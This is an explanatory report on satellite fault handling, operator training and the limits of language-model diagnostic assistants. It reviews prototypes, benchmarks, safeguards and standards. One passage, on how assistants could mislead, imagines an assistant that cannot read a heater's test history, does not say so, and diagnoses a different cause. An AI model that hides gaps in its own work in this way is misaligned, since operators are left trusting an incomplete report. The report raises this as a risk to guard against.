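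In the Mars version, the crew must interpret more than 30 alarms in the first half hour, before a reply to any question could reach them. They must work out which equipment will overheat first, switch some of it off and start recovering the pump. They must also find the jammed valve themselves, since controllers on Earth would not send troubleshooting commands based on old data. If the crew wrongly believed that the valve had responded, they might let dangerously cold fluid circulate until it froze a heat exchanger and caused an ammonia leak. McTigue and colleagues add that current training encourages astronauts to follow the ground's procedures exactly, which prepares them poorly for a fault that has no procedure.

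Parisi and colleagues did not test the scenario on a crew, and they describe their timeline, in which everything goes right, as optimistic. Satellite operators also have an easier job than the crew in most respects. Nobody's life depends on the cooling, the engineer is usually a telephone call away, and safe mode often gives them days to respond. But Parisi and colleagues' method of sorting tasks by urgency works just as well for a satellite. When a battery is draining, the operator has to reduce the load before the next eclipse, while the search for the cause can usually wait until morning. An operator who can reduce the load without help can safely leave that search to an expert.

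## Can an AI assistant replace the missing expert?

If an operator has made a faulty satellite safe but no expert is free to find the cause, an assistant built on a language model might help. A language model generates text from patterns in its training data and from the text it receives with a question. The training data may cover batteries in general, but the model needs telemetry and documents to answer questions about heater 2 on a particular satellite. An assistant therefore combines the model with software that looks these up.

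### How the DLR prototype works

The German Aerospace Center's prototype, which Campanelli and Hiebl presented in 2025, has three main programs that run at the same time. The telemetry agent fetches readings from the control system and compares them with preset rules, such as a minimum voltage or an expected change of state. The reporting agent uses the language model to write a regular summary of the satellite's condition. The procedure agent answers the operator's questions, diagnoses faults and proposes commands.

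The procedure agent looks up documents through retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Before operations begin, a script cuts the command definitions, procedures and system descriptions into short passages.
2. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When the agent needs information, it converts its query in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest lists.
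4. The language model reads those passages along with the latest telemetry and writes an answer.

The search finds passages that resemble the query, but they may not apply to the fault. If the documents don't cover the fault, the search will still return the closest matches.

Campanelli and Hiebl demonstrate the system by simulating a damaged solar panel. An operator enters a command that halves the panel's output in the simulator. The battery voltage falls to 23.5 volts, below the preset limit of 24, and an alert appears. When the operator asks for a diagnosis, the agent finds that the solar array's voltage is also low, at 18 volts, although the satellite is in sunlight. It retrieves a procedure that suggests checking each panel and, if the satellite is generating too little power, switching off some equipment. It reports that the satellite is generating too little power, possibly because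 a panel is damaged.

The operator then asks how to reduce the load. The agent proposes switching off a non-essential unit, and the operator clicks "Confirm". After the agent sends the command, the telemetry agent detects that the switch has turned off and the battery is draining more slowly.

This is weaker as a test of diagnosis because, in the published account, the agent attributes the low voltage to "the recently simulated panel degradation". An agent working only from telemetry and manuals would not know that the degradation was simulated. Either the agent had information that revealed the answer, or the account is partly an illustration written by people who knew it. The account introduces several readings with "e.g.", which suggests an illustration.

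The agent also moves on to load shedding without checking the individual panels or ruling out other causes. A flat panel turned 60 degrees away from the Sun loses about half its power too, so a pointing error could produce similar readings. Switching off a unit would be a sensible first step in either case, but if the cause were a pointing error, a team that accepted the agent's diagnosis would look for damage on a healthy panel.

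The demonstration shows that the chain from alert to command can work in a simulator, for one fault that the alarm rules and the documents both covered. Campanelli and Hiebl report no success rate and leave measuring diagnostic accuracy and the value of the confirmation step to future work. They used small models, such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, that could run on local computers. Newer models are far more capable, so the prototype is a poor guide to what an assistant could do now.

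### ESA's assistants and a trial in Japan

Campanelli and Hiebl mention that ESA already uses an anomaly assistant on operational missions. In an undated account of its AI roadmap, ESA describes a language-model application that helps flight control teams find the root cause of anomalies, a task they otherwise do by hand. It was in use on "only two ESA missions", and ESA was still refining its plan to extend it to others. ESA does not report in this account how often the assistant is right.

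ESA has published more about a related assistant for the engineers who look after its ground stations. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes Engi, a chat program meant to resemble a colleague who remembers every past investigation. Engi searches incident logs, anomaly reports and the emails and chats in which engineers discussed a problem. A separate model then checks whether the answer is based on the retrieved text, because language models sometimes make things up (hallucinate). In May 2025 the developers were still working to reduce hallucination.

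An assistant that can search emails could be valuable. SOHO's manufacturer had emailed the flight team an explanation of the rule about restarting Gyro A, and an assistant like Engi might have found that email on the night of the loss. But somebody would have had to ask about Gyro A, which the team did not suspect.

The assistant also depends on the quality of old records. At ESA's ground stations, the engineer who notices an incident assigns it a likely cause, which more experienced colleagues may change later. Policella and colleagues found that there was no official record of the reasons for these changes. One of the assistant's two methods for classifying a new incident is a majority vote among the most similar old ones. If three of the five most similar incidents have the same wrong label, the vote will repeat the mistake. Engineers who tried early versions wanted to see the list of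 similar incidents on the screen so that they could verify their conclusions. The list also gives them a chance to catch wrong labels.

In Japan, the satellite operator Sky Perfect JSAT and the start-up Eques ran a proof of concept in 2026 that used AI for station-keeping, the manoeuvres that hold a geostationary satellite in position. According to Telecompaper's *Sky Perfect Jsat and Eques test AI-assisted satellite operations*, people doing this work must assess the satellite's condition, review previous cases and predict how a manoeuvre will change the orbit. A presentation by SKY Perfect JSAT (2024) distinguishes controllers, who work in real time, from engineers, who work offline. Assessment and planning appear to belong to the engineers, so the trial applied AI to expert work. Station-keeping is an easier place to start than diagnosis because it is planned and recurring, and tracking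 the satellite afterwards shows whether the prediction was right.

### What tests of language models have found

Language models have had trouble with raw telemetry. *PHOENIX* summarises a nine-task benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026). General-purpose models performed reasonably well on single channels but failed when they had to consider several together, and giving them retrieved documents did not help. This is a serious weakness for diagnosis, since diagnosing even a simple battery fault involves comparing voltage, current and sunlight. Developers can partly avoid the problem by having an anomaly detector process the numbers and giving the language model a summary.

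*PHOENIX* concludes that only fine-tuning, meaning further training on spacecraft data, can make these models reliable. Its developers have an interest in that conclusion because they are proposing a fine-tuned system, and another experiment only partly supports it. *SatOps-Decision* (2026) tested a model that chooses between actions for a satellite's communication system. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the standard test from 42.5% to 85.3%. When the information came as operators' notes, its accuracy was only 47.4%, compared with 56.9% for another model. It had apparently learned the format of the standard test as well as the skill of choosing actions. Simple fixed rules solved every case that specified all the relevant information, so the model would be most useful for incomplete, untidy cases, which it handled worst.

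Models can also make poor decisions even when they have the right numbers. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) gave language models ten spacecraft anomalies and a fixed list of responses to each. In one, a probe at Saturn's moon Titan had 10% less power than it needed, and one model, DeepSeek, consistently chose to continue full scientific work. Across the experiment, decisions changed little when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' answers. An operator who asked the same model twice would therefore usually get the same answer and could mistake it for confirmation.

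The most informative scores come from outside spaceflight. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), researchers shifted the centre of gravity of a simulated underwater vehicle and asked four models to list the three most likely causes of its behaviour. The ranges cover three versions of the prompt.

| Model | True cause among the top three | True cause ranked first |
|---|---|---|
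| gpt-5.5 | 85–90% | 43–75% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 60–78% | 20–30% |
| gemma4:12b | 30–42% | 8–13% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 10–28% | 0–5% |

The three smaller models ran locally, as DLR's did, and ranked the true cause first much less often than gpt-5.5. An organisation that keeps its telemetry off outside computers for security may therefore have to accept a weaker assistant. One of the local models, gemma4:12b, recommended abandoning the mission in every trial where the fault was manageable, the opposite of DeepSeek's error.

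The gap between the two columns matters for operators who lack expertise. With the prompt on which gpt-5.5 did worst at ranking, the true cause was first in 43% of trials and among the top three in 85%. An operator who always accepted the first suggestion would be right 43% of the time. To gain the other 42 percentage points, the operator would have to be able to test the suggestions and pick out the true cause every time it was listed. With the other two prompts, the gaps were only 10 and 20 points.

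Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on spacecraft faults that are missing from the documentation, although these are the faults where a team most needs an expert. Such a test would be fairly easy to build in a simulator like DLR's. Researchers could remove every passage about a fault from the documents, simulate the fault, and see whether the assistant identifies the cause, reports that it cannot, or wrongly attributes the fault to a cause described in the remaining documents.

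### What an assistant could do better than a person

An assistant can search far more text than anybody could remember. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) gives the example of reports from early mission design studies, which are typically 200 to 300 pages long. At two minutes a page, reading one takes seven to ten hours, while a satellite's pass over a ground station may last ten minutes. Bensch, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) report that the team controlling Columbus, Europe's laboratory on the International Space Station, has to memorise a great deal of text and answer questions in real time. The case-based program GT-FIXIT showed in the 1990s that quick access to old cases can improve diagnosis, and a language model can also search records that nobody has organised into cases.

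An AI assistant could also draft a chronology of a fault from logs and alarms, and suggest which checks to do next. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) argues that many faults are ambiguous rather than catastrophic, and that the hard part is working out which subsystem changed first and which changes followed from it. If a satellite has switched several units by itself between passes, a draft chronology could save an engineer much of the first hour of diagnosis.

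An assistant is also available at 3 a.m. and can work on many satellites at once. In the earlier example of 40 satellites in safe mode, two experts diagnosed only two satellites before time ran out for the rest. Forty copies of an assistant could each examine one satellite in parallel.

A language model's general knowledge may also cover what a project's documents leave out. The designers of Lewis did not realise that their safe mode could become unstable, so searching their manuals would not have turned up a warning. But the instability of a body spinning about its middle axis is standard physics, and a capable current model could explain it if somebody described the satellite's shape and spin. The model might not raise the problem without a prompt, but a simulator test could show whether it would.

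Finally, these systems are improving quickly. The results for gpt-5.5 are already out of date, because OpenAI has since released stronger models. Any list of what an assistant cannot diagnose will probably become obsolete well within a satellite's lifetime.

### How an assistant could mislead its users

A wrong diagnosis from a language model can be as fluent and detailed as a right one. Human experts also make confident mistakes, as the manufacturer's engineer did on SOHO, but an unsure expert may hesitate or ask for time to look something up. Written advice may not give an operator these signs of doubt.

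Gaps in the documents create a different risk. DLR's prototype had procedures and command definitions, but Campanelli and Hiebl left hardware manuals, analyses of possible failures and reports of past anomalies to be added later. Without these documents, an assistant might be able to explain how to switch off a heater but not how long the equipment beside it can survive without heat. It also cannot retrieve knowledge that the factory's test team never wrote down.

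An assistant may also fail to mention problems that kept it from doing its work. Suppose it can't open the heater's test history, doesn't say so, and diagnoses a weak solar panel. The operator will assume the history contained nothing relevant. Ordinary software could prevent this mistake by listing every file and telemetry channel the assistant failed to read, so the operator would not have to rely on the assistant's own report.

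Using one AI assistant on many satellites at once also multiplies its mistakes. If forty copies read the same faulty manual, they could recommend the same harmful command for the whole fleet, whereas human experts might make different errors.

### Judging advice one could not have produced

Developers usually answer these worries by pointing out that a person approves each command. But an operator who needs the assistant because they lack knowledge may be unable to tell good advice from bad.

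Bayes' rule shows how much an approval should raise confidence in a proposal. Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, so the odds that any one is right are 9 to 1. An expert approves 81 of the right proposals and one of the wrong ones, so the odds that an approved proposal is right are 81 to 1. A newcomer who finds every proposal equally convincing approves 90% of each kind, or 81 right ones and nine wrong ones. This stops one bad command and holds up nine good ones, but the odds that an approved proposal is right are still 9 to 1.

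Real operators will fall somewhere between these two. Even a newcomer may know something the assistant doesn't, for example that a colleague is testing the payload that afternoon. A newcomer can also catch obvious errors, such as a command addressed to the wrong satellite.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An operator who would never have thought of a stuck heater can still look at the heater's current once somebody suggests it. The check helps only if another cause could have produced a different result. For example, low solar panel output in sunlight is evidence against a stuck heater, but it does not show whether a panel is weak or pointing the wrong way. An operator could ask the assistant for possible causes and a reading that would distinguish them, then take that reading independently. This requires less knowledge of the satellite than finding the cause unaided,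 but it fails if the assistant also misses the true cause.

Some developers underestimate the problem. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* says that its assistant significantly lowers the skill barrier for detecting anomalies, because users can ask for an analysis in conversation instead of programming it. Specialists still maintain the algorithms behind it. Removing the need to program does little harm, since an operator can judge a result without having written the code. But operators use their understanding of batteries to judge results, so it is riskier to remove the need for that understanding.

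The same tension appears in AURA, an assistant for underwater robots. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as making diagnosis easier for people who are not robotics experts. AURA can only advise, and the operator makes the final decision on every diagnosis. AURA then saves the approved diagnosis as an example for later ones. In one illustration, a robot's compass reads 35 degrees when it should read 2, and the operator confirms magnetic interference as the cause. When a similar error occurs later, AURA describes it as consistent with previously validated cases of interference.

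If the first operator was wrong and the compass was failing, the second operator receives the same wrong diagnosis, recorded as a success. Buchholz and colleagues describe the saved examples as "expert-validated", but that is true only if the person who approved them was an expert. A safer system would record who approved each diagnosis and which measurement confirmed it, and would treat any diagnosis without this record as a guess.

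### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Several safeguards could protect a satellite from bad advice even if the operator doesn't recognise it. One is to begin with steps that the team can reverse, provided that the satellite can survive the consequences until somebody notices any mistake and has another pass in which to correct it. Switching off a camera to save power does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, but switching off a heater may be unsafe if a fuel line could freeze within two hours. SOHO's team could have reversed the command that switched off Gyro B, but they lost the satellite before they realised that they needed to. Engineers can list safe steps in advance. The operator would still depend on their knowledge, but wouldn't have to reach them in the middle of the night.

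Trying a command in a simulator first would probably catch errors like the wrong signs in Hitomi's thruster settings. It would not have exposed the flaw in Lewis's safe mode, because the simulation left out the thruster imbalance that caused the trouble. Simulating a repair also requires the team to assume a cause. If they test load shedding on a simulated satellite with a weak panel, the repair will look successful even if the real satellite has a different fault. The team could avoid this by testing the command against every cause they haven't ruled out and sending it only if the simulated satellite survives in every case.

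AURA uses simulation differently, running a virtual copy of the robot alongside the real one. The copy does not have to be perfect, because the software learns how the two normally differ and raises an alarm when the difference is unusual. For a single measurement, the score is ((x − μ)/σ)², where x is the current difference, μ the usual difference and σ its normal spread. In an invented satellite example, the real battery is usually 0.1 volts below the simulated one, with a spread of 0.05. If it is suddenly 0.3 volts below, the score is (0.2/0.05)² = 16, well above the threshold of about 6.6, which chance alone would exceed only 1% of the time. This gives an operator evidence that does not come from a language model. However, AURA gradually adjusts what counts as normal while operators believe the robot is healthy, so it could miss slow wear.

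Fixed rules can block commands that are always dangerous, however persuasive the reason for them, but they don't provide a way to fix the problem. In *SatOps-Decision*, recovery depended on the model proposing something useful. With a checker examining its proposals in 24 test events, the specially trained model restored only four or five of them, while the version without that training restored eight with the same kind of checker.

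One language model can review another's work. *Onnes* (2026), a simulator for diagnosing faults in the cooling equipment of quantum computers, divides the job into five roles, one of which can veto unsafe actions. In its main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 plays all five roles using one window of telemetry. Separate roles can catch a careless action, but a model reviewing its own diagnosis may repeat the misunderstanding that produced it.

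Using two different models helps less if they read the same documents. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If instead a faulty manual misleads both in 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent, both are wrong in about 5.3% of cases. ESA's check on whether Engi's answers are based on retrieved text has a similar limit, because an answer can match a document that describes a different fault.

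The remaining safeguard is to call an expert when the evidence conflicts. This rule would have applied to SOHO, where two gyroscopes disagreed, although the experts present would still have needed to take the time to check. To follow the rule, an assistant must recognise when the evidence cannot settle the question. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) proposes testing this for failures in software agents by introducing two different faults that leave identical records, then checking whether a model still names a single cause. A satellite version could use a worn gyroscope and a faulty thermometer that produce the same readings. A model that always blamed the gyroscope would be right half the time, but it should fail every time because it had no grounds for its answer.

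Escalation also works only if there is an expert to call. When the assistant answers "I don't know" about an old satellite whose designers have all retired, the operator has only safe mode and the documents to fall back on.

### Is AI ready to run spacecraft?

The case for adopting AI quickly rests largely on the growing number of spacecraft. In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, an opinion article on Space.com, Halliwell (2026) argues that growing constellations are becoming too difficult for people to manage, and asks whether the industry will let AI help. ESA faces a milder form of this pressure, and De Canio and colleagues write that its operations centre wants to fly twice as many missions by 2030 with the help of AI. Developers are also giving language models more tasks. *SatMend* (2026), for example, uses them to prepare repairs to satellites' software when contact with the ground is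 intermittent.

Others want people to keep the final decision. Buchholz and colleagues write that opaque language models still cannot replace human operators where safety is critical. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* would leave final decisions to the operator and to planning tools that engineers have already validated. Campanelli and Hiebl hold that a person must confirm every command that changes the spacecraft's state.

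The two sides disagree more about who should have authority over which actions than about whether AI is useful. Much of a satellite's routine work already runs without approval, and the one-day Hivemind trial in 2026 suggests that AI can take on more of it. But neither is evidence of how well AI would handle unfamiliar faults. Advocates of autonomy have not yet published results on such faults, nor have advocates of human control shown that operators without expert knowledge can tell when an assistant is wrong.

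The answer may also differ between organisations. A company with thousands of similar satellites can let an assistant act on a few, measure how often it is right and accept an occasional loss, but an agency with one telescope cannot test an assistant that way.

The value of an assistant also depends on whom it would replace. An expert who uses one to search records and draft a chronology can reject its bad ideas, so even a fallible assistant saves time. If it cut the expert work on each hard case from 20 hours to 12, the company with ten such cases a month would save 80 hours, and its experts would still make every decision. An operator with no expert to call is less able to reject bad advice, but also has less to lose by asking. If one of six units is draining the battery, a random guess is right about 17% of the time, so an assistant could be wrong quite often and still do better. The operator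 can benefit from those better odds if the satellite will survive the suggested test even when the suggestion is wrong.

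## How can operators stay able to act?

An operator who can put a satellite into a stable state and tell whether it is staying there has time to reach an expert or question an AI assistant. Stabilising and monitoring a satellite takes less knowledge than finding the cause of a fault. Operators still have to practise this, and automation removes most of the everyday chances to do so.

### Why supervisors may need more training

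Managers often expect automation to reduce the need for training. The US Army Research Laboratory reached the opposite conclusion about air defence, where the Patriot missile system can choose and engage targets while its crew watches. Patriot intercepted ballistic missiles in this mode in both Gulf wars, but it also misidentified and fired on friendly forces. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, give several reasons why supervising such a system can take more training than running it by hand:

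- Supervisors have to know how the automation should behave, or they will not notice when it goes wrong.
- They must learn to work both with the automation and without it.
- Automated systems tend to be more complex, which makes them harder to learn.
- Crew members interact less when software does the work, so they lose practice at working as a team.

This is a review of earlier research, much of it on factories and cockpits. The second reason depends on people having to take over by hand, which is rarely necessary for a satellite with a reliable safe mode. The first applies fully to satellites, because the operator still has to judge whether an automatic recovery has worked.

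Hawley and colleagues also pass on advice to teach operators how reliable the automation is, why it fails, and which situations make failure more likely. A satellite operator might learn, for example, that an anomaly detector misses six in ten events and tends to miss slow changes.

### Simulator sessions with injected faults

In these sessions, an instructor introduces a fault into a simulated satellite, and the operators deal with it as they would on a real pass. Most control centres will think first of hardware faults that have a written procedure, but the sessions should also include two other kinds of fault.

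Training can include faults in the automation. The instructor might freeze the data going into an anomaly detector so that it keeps reporting a healthy satellite, make a script skip a command, or have an AI assistant give a fluent but wrong diagnosis. The operators then practise checking the software against readings that do not pass through it.

Operators can also train on a fault that has no written procedure. Hawley and colleagues repeat Bainbridge's point that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and add that engineers may not know how a system would behave even under some faults they can predict. But an instructor can simulate a known fault that is new to the operators. The session can't teach them how to fix the next unfamiliar fault, but it can teach them a method, which is to stabilise the satellite, look for an independent measurement, and avoid commands that would take a working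 unit out of service.

The sessions should concentrate on emergencies. Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap*, summarise research from the armed forces, medicine and aviation which found that people remember routine procedures with little practice but quickly forget how to do complex and emergency tasks. They recommend short refresher sessions on low-cost simulators. They also suggest occasional unannounced drills, since people watch more carefully when they expect something to happen. Unlike a false alarm, a drill gives operators something to find when they investigate.

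Practising faults on a simulator mainly requires staff time, an instructor who can invent good faults, and the simulator. Many missions already have one because they used it to check their procedures before launch. But a simulator contains its builders' mistakes, so a crew that trained on the Lewis satellite's simulator would have become more confident in a safe mode that did not work.

### GT-VITA, a tutor for satellite controllers

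NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used a simulator in this way in the 1990s. Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech built a program called GT-VITA, which taught new controllers three things:

1. **Facts**, such as what a piece of equipment is and what it does.
2. **Procedures**, which the program first demonstrated and then coached the student through.
3. **Real-time skill**, meaning the ability to use the facts and procedures during a simulated pass, when several things need attention at once.

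The third part matters most for unfamiliar failures, because someone can know every procedure and still not see which one to use. In the later practice lessons, the tutor stepped in only at critical moments.

Sixteen NASA employees, none of whom had worked as a controller, tried GT-VITA for six to nine hours each in 1991. All of them thought it would be useful for training novices. NASA then made it the foundation of required training for all its satellite ground controllers, and Mitchell reports that the agency was still using a version in 1999.

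Few training programs for satellite operators have got as far as GT-VITA. But all sixteen people in its trial used it, so the trial could not show whether they learned more than they would have from ordinary training. *A tutor for satellite system operators* (Mitchell and Govindaraj, 1989) compared an earlier tutor from the same university with conventional hands-on experience, and people trained with the tutor did not perform uniformly better. NASA's adoption of GT-VITA shows that the agency found it practical, but it is not evidence that controllers became better at handling faults they had never seen.

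### Manual passes and tedious tasks

A less time-consuming measure is to have each operator occasionally fly a real pass by hand, with the automation switched off or only advising. At an hour a week, this would take each operator about 50 hours a year. The developers of NASA's SERS software estimate that using it for lights-out operation saved each mission at least 15,000 hours a year, so one operator's manual passes would use well under 1% of the saving.

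Nobody appears to have tested whether manual passes help satellite operators deal with failures. Research on fading skills gives some reason to doubt it, because an ordinary pass exercises the routine skills that last longest anyway. A supervisor could make the practice more demanding by asking the operator to predict each reading before sending the command. A wrong prediction would reveal a gap in the operator's understanding while the satellite is still healthy. Manual commanding also brings back the risk of typing errors, so these passes should use commands that do no harm if sent twice or in the wrong order.

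Another proposal is to keep some tedious tasks manual, even if software would do them better, so that operators know exactly what is going on when a problem arises. Fox and colleagues cite this principle from research on dividing work between people and computers, but they offer no test of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the staff savings they advertise in the same report.

Having operators do a task by hand helps them stay able to act only if the task makes them think about the satellite's condition. Copying battery voltages into a log is a poor choice, because people can do it without thinking about the numbers. Writing a short handover note on which units changed state that day, and why, would be better because the operator has to understand the changes to explain them. On a lights-out mission, the person who checks the satellite each morning could write the note in ten minutes.

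### Introducing automation in stages

Operators also learn about new software by working alongside it before they depend on it. Fox and colleagues recommend raising the level of automation gradually and introducing remote working in two steps, first across a single base and then from people's homes.

Mitchell describes a more detailed plan for Apprentice, the program meant to learn by watching operators. Operators would correct its mistakes until it could handle the usual range of situations, and it would run passes with nobody present only after that. The plan was untested as of 1999.

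This trial period helps operators as well as the software, because they learn where its judgement differs from theirs. It also costs more than either manual or automatic operation, since the team pays for the software and still does all the work. Experience with Genie, Goddard's earlier program for unattended passes, supports running a trial first, because a team that had gone straight to unattended nights would have lost passes while finding out how often Genie needed help.

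A control centre needs a rule for moving to the next stage. Suppose software completes 300 passes in a row without help. A program that failed on 1% of passes would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so the true failure rate is probably below 1%. At five passes a day, 300 passes take two months. If none of them included a serious fault, the result justifies letting the software run routine passes but not handle emergencies, which need a separate trial in a simulator.

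### Lessons from aircrews and air traffic control

Two proposals from 2025 would bring methods from aviation to satellite control. The first would adopt crew resource management, training in teamwork and catching errors before they do harm. Airlines developed it after a series of accidents in the 1970s in which crews failed to communicate even though the aircraft were working. Crews learn to brief one another, cross-check each other's actions, and speak up when a senior colleague seems to be wrong.

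Goldberg and Waltz argue that satellite teams need the same training because they also have long quiet periods, sudden emergencies and, in military units, ranks that discourage juniors from objecting. The loss of contact with SOHO fits their argument, since nobody insisted on the formal review that the rules required. A team trained to ask "what would we see if we were wrong?" might have looked at the thruster firings.

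But Goldberg and Waltz did not test the training on satellite operators. They write that satellite operations have not adopted it systematically, though they mention one exception, a NASA team that assesses collision risks. They recommend research with working operators. Three of their four case studies come from crewed spaceflight. The fourth is the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, in which communication failed between two organisations rather than within a crew.

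The second proposal, from MITRE, applies research on air traffic controllers. Both jobs depend on technology, run around the clock and swing between boredom and overload. Three of the findings have fairly direct uses:

- Alertness is usually lowest between about three and five in the morning, with a second dip twelve hours later. A team could avoid starting a risky recovery at those times if the satellite is stable.
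- Monotonous, partly automated work causes more mental fatigue than demanding work does, so a quiet shift may also need breaks.
- People report mistakes and near misses only if their employer does not punish them for it.

MITRE did not test these measures on satellite operators either. The comparison works well for a control room staffed overnight but is weaker for an on-call engineer asleep at home. Better reporting looks like the most promising measure because it would record rushed recoveries and wrong diagnoses that ended well, which accident investigations don't cover.

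### A sample exercise

The following exercise is invented. A satellite in low orbit passes its ground station for ten minutes every 90 minutes. As a pass begins, in sunlight, the onboard software reports that a gyroscope failed and that it switched to the spare. It also reports that the recovery succeeded, with a pointing error of only 0.2 degrees. But the solar panels are delivering 20% less current than at the same point in the previous orbit, which doesn't fit that report. The battery is at 65%, and the team's rule is to keep it above 50%. Only one engineer knows the pointing system, and that engineer is on a flight and cannot be reached for an hour, by which time the pass will be over.

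The reported pointing error proves little, because the software calculates it from the spare gyroscope. If that gyroscope is wrong, the satellite could be turning while the software reports that it is still, as happened on Hitomi. Outside safe mode, this satellite has no other sensor that measures the direction of the Sun. The instructor prepares two versions, which look the same at first.

| | Failed panel section | Drifting satellite |
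|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | One of five sections has stopped working | The panels are 37 degrees off the Sun, and the angle grows by 20 degrees an hour |
| Current shortfall during the pass | Stays at 20% | Grows from 20% to 24% |
| Shortfall at the next pass | 20% | About 60% |
| Battery at the next pass | 55% | About 45% |
| Right decision | Reduce the load and wait for the engineer | Command safe mode before the pass ends |

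(The current from a flat panel is proportional to the cosine of its angle to the Sun, and the cosine of 37 degrees is 0.8. The battery figures assume that a 20% shortfall costs ten percentage points an orbit and that larger shortfalls cost proportionally more.)

A competent operator should:

1. treat the recovery as unconfirmed, whatever the message says;
2. read the panel current at the start of the pass and again several minutes later;
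3. estimate the battery level at the next pass;
4. if the shortfall is steady, switch off a load from the approved list and leave both gyroscopes alone;
5. if the shortfall is growing, check that safe mode does not steer by the suspect gyroscope, then command it;
6. save the telemetry and leave the engineer a message with the readings, the times and every command sent.

To pass, the operator has to make the right decision in both versions, name the reading it was based on, and send no command that disables a working unit. The operator doesn't have to name the hidden cause. An operator who correctly suspects the spare gyroscope but switches it off at once, without asking what else is steering the satellite, should fail, because SOHO's team lost contact after a similar step.

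Waiting when the satellite is drifting is the more serious mistake because it could lose the satellite, while going to safe mode when a panel section has failed loses only some observing time. An operator who commands safe mode every time will keep the satellite alive but has not shown that they can tell the two cases apart. Someone who chose at random would get both right one time in four, so instructors should run the exercise more than once and change the details each time.

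### What standards and laws require

European standards cover competence and override in separate documents. On competence, ECSS (2008) requires a written training plan, realistic simulations, rehearsals of satellite and ground-system contingencies, and a training record for each team member. Before the mission begins, the team must show in realistic scenarios that its staff are qualified. The training clause sets no pass mark. It also sets no interval for refresher sessions, so a team could meet it before launch and then let its skills fade.

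The 2025 ECSS standard for the satellite itself is much more specific about override. It requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually and to command every onboard device directly. The ground can disable automatic entry into safe mode as a last resort, but only through a safeguard such as requiring two separate commands. Recovery from safe mode must take place under ground control.

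These powers are useful only to someone who understands their consequences. In normal operation, a function that the ground has disabled stays disabled until the ground enables it again. SOHO's team mistakenly left the automatic restart of Gyro A disabled. The standard now requires regular telemetry to show the status of every onboard monitoring and recovery function, so operators can spot a disabled function if they read the telemetry.

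The same document defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission:

| Level | What the satellite does |
|---|---|
| E1 | Follows real-time control from the ground, with limited functions of its own for safety |
| E2 | Runs a schedule that the ground has prepared |
| E3 | Reacts to events and runs onboard procedures |
| E4 | Replans its work to reach a goal |

The levels describe only the satellite. An AI agent in the control centre could send every command to an E1 satellite and the standard would still count this as control from the ground, so "ground control" does not guarantee that a person made the decision.

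Each mission must also set a minimum time, in hours, before the ground ever has to react, and the number of days safe mode must last without help. A satellite that met these requirements would survive the drifting version of the exercise on its own, provided the minimum was longer than an hour or two. The exercise tests whether the operator notices that the required protection has failed. Missions can also adapt the requirements, since ECSS expects each one to select those that suit its needs.

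The American evidence describes practice rather than written standards. In the 1990s, NASA required controllers to take training based on GT-VITA. The US Space Force relies on courses, certification and a rotation that reserves time for training. Public accounts do not specify which failures an operator must be able to handle alone.

A proposed European law may eventually add obligations for satellite operators. The International Bar Association's *EU Space Act* describes the European Commission's 2025 proposal as the first comprehensive EU-wide framework for space activities, with common rules on safety, cybersecurity, resilience and sustainability. The proposal was not yet law in May 2026. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update* (2026) reports that every member state still had a formal reservation about the text, and that governments disagreed about its scope and who would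 enforce it. MITRE notes that no worldwide standard covers human factors for satellite operators.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Critics of such training can reasonably object that a company with hundreds of satellites cannot rehearse failures on all of them, and that better automation or safer satellites would do more good for the same money.

The first half of the objection is mistaken because the cost of training depends mainly on how many people need it, not on how many satellites they operate. If a company with 400 satellites has ten operators and two experts, and each spends four hours a month in a simulator, the total is 576 hours a year, or about a quarter of one full-time post. That is less than an hour and a half per satellite. A team of three operators with three satellites would spend 48 hours per satellite on the same programme, so small teams have more reason to object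 to the cost.

The training also has to achieve different things for different missions. Suppose the programme costs $150,000 a year, including the instructor and the simulator's upkeep. If a satellite costs $1 million, the training pays for itself by saving one every six or seven years. For a telescope that costs as much as Hitomi, $273 million, it would only have to reduce the yearly chance of loss by about one in 1,800. A large fleet can tolerate the occasional loss of a single satellite, but losing forty $1 million satellites at once would cost more than 200 years of the training budget. Its operators should therefore mostly rehearse failures that many satellites share, such as a faulty software update.

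The argument for safer design is stronger, because a design that works protects the satellite at all times, whoever is on duty. ECSS now requires fault detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors, which addresses the weakness that let Hitomi's error go unnoticed. It also requires safe mode to reach a stable condition from any starting point, which addresses the weakness that destroyed Lewis. A thorough test of safe mode should take priority over a year of drills if a mission can't do both.

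But when designers lack knowledge, as the Lewis team did, a requirement does not supply it. Better automation also leaves operators less prepared for the failures that remain, so some of the money should still be spent on practice.

Nobody seems to have measured how many satellites a company would save by spending a given sum on training instead of design. The better choice depends partly on timing. Before launch, money usually does the most good in design, while engineers can still add a sensor or correct a safe mode. After launch, the team can change only the satellite's software, the ground systems and its own skills.
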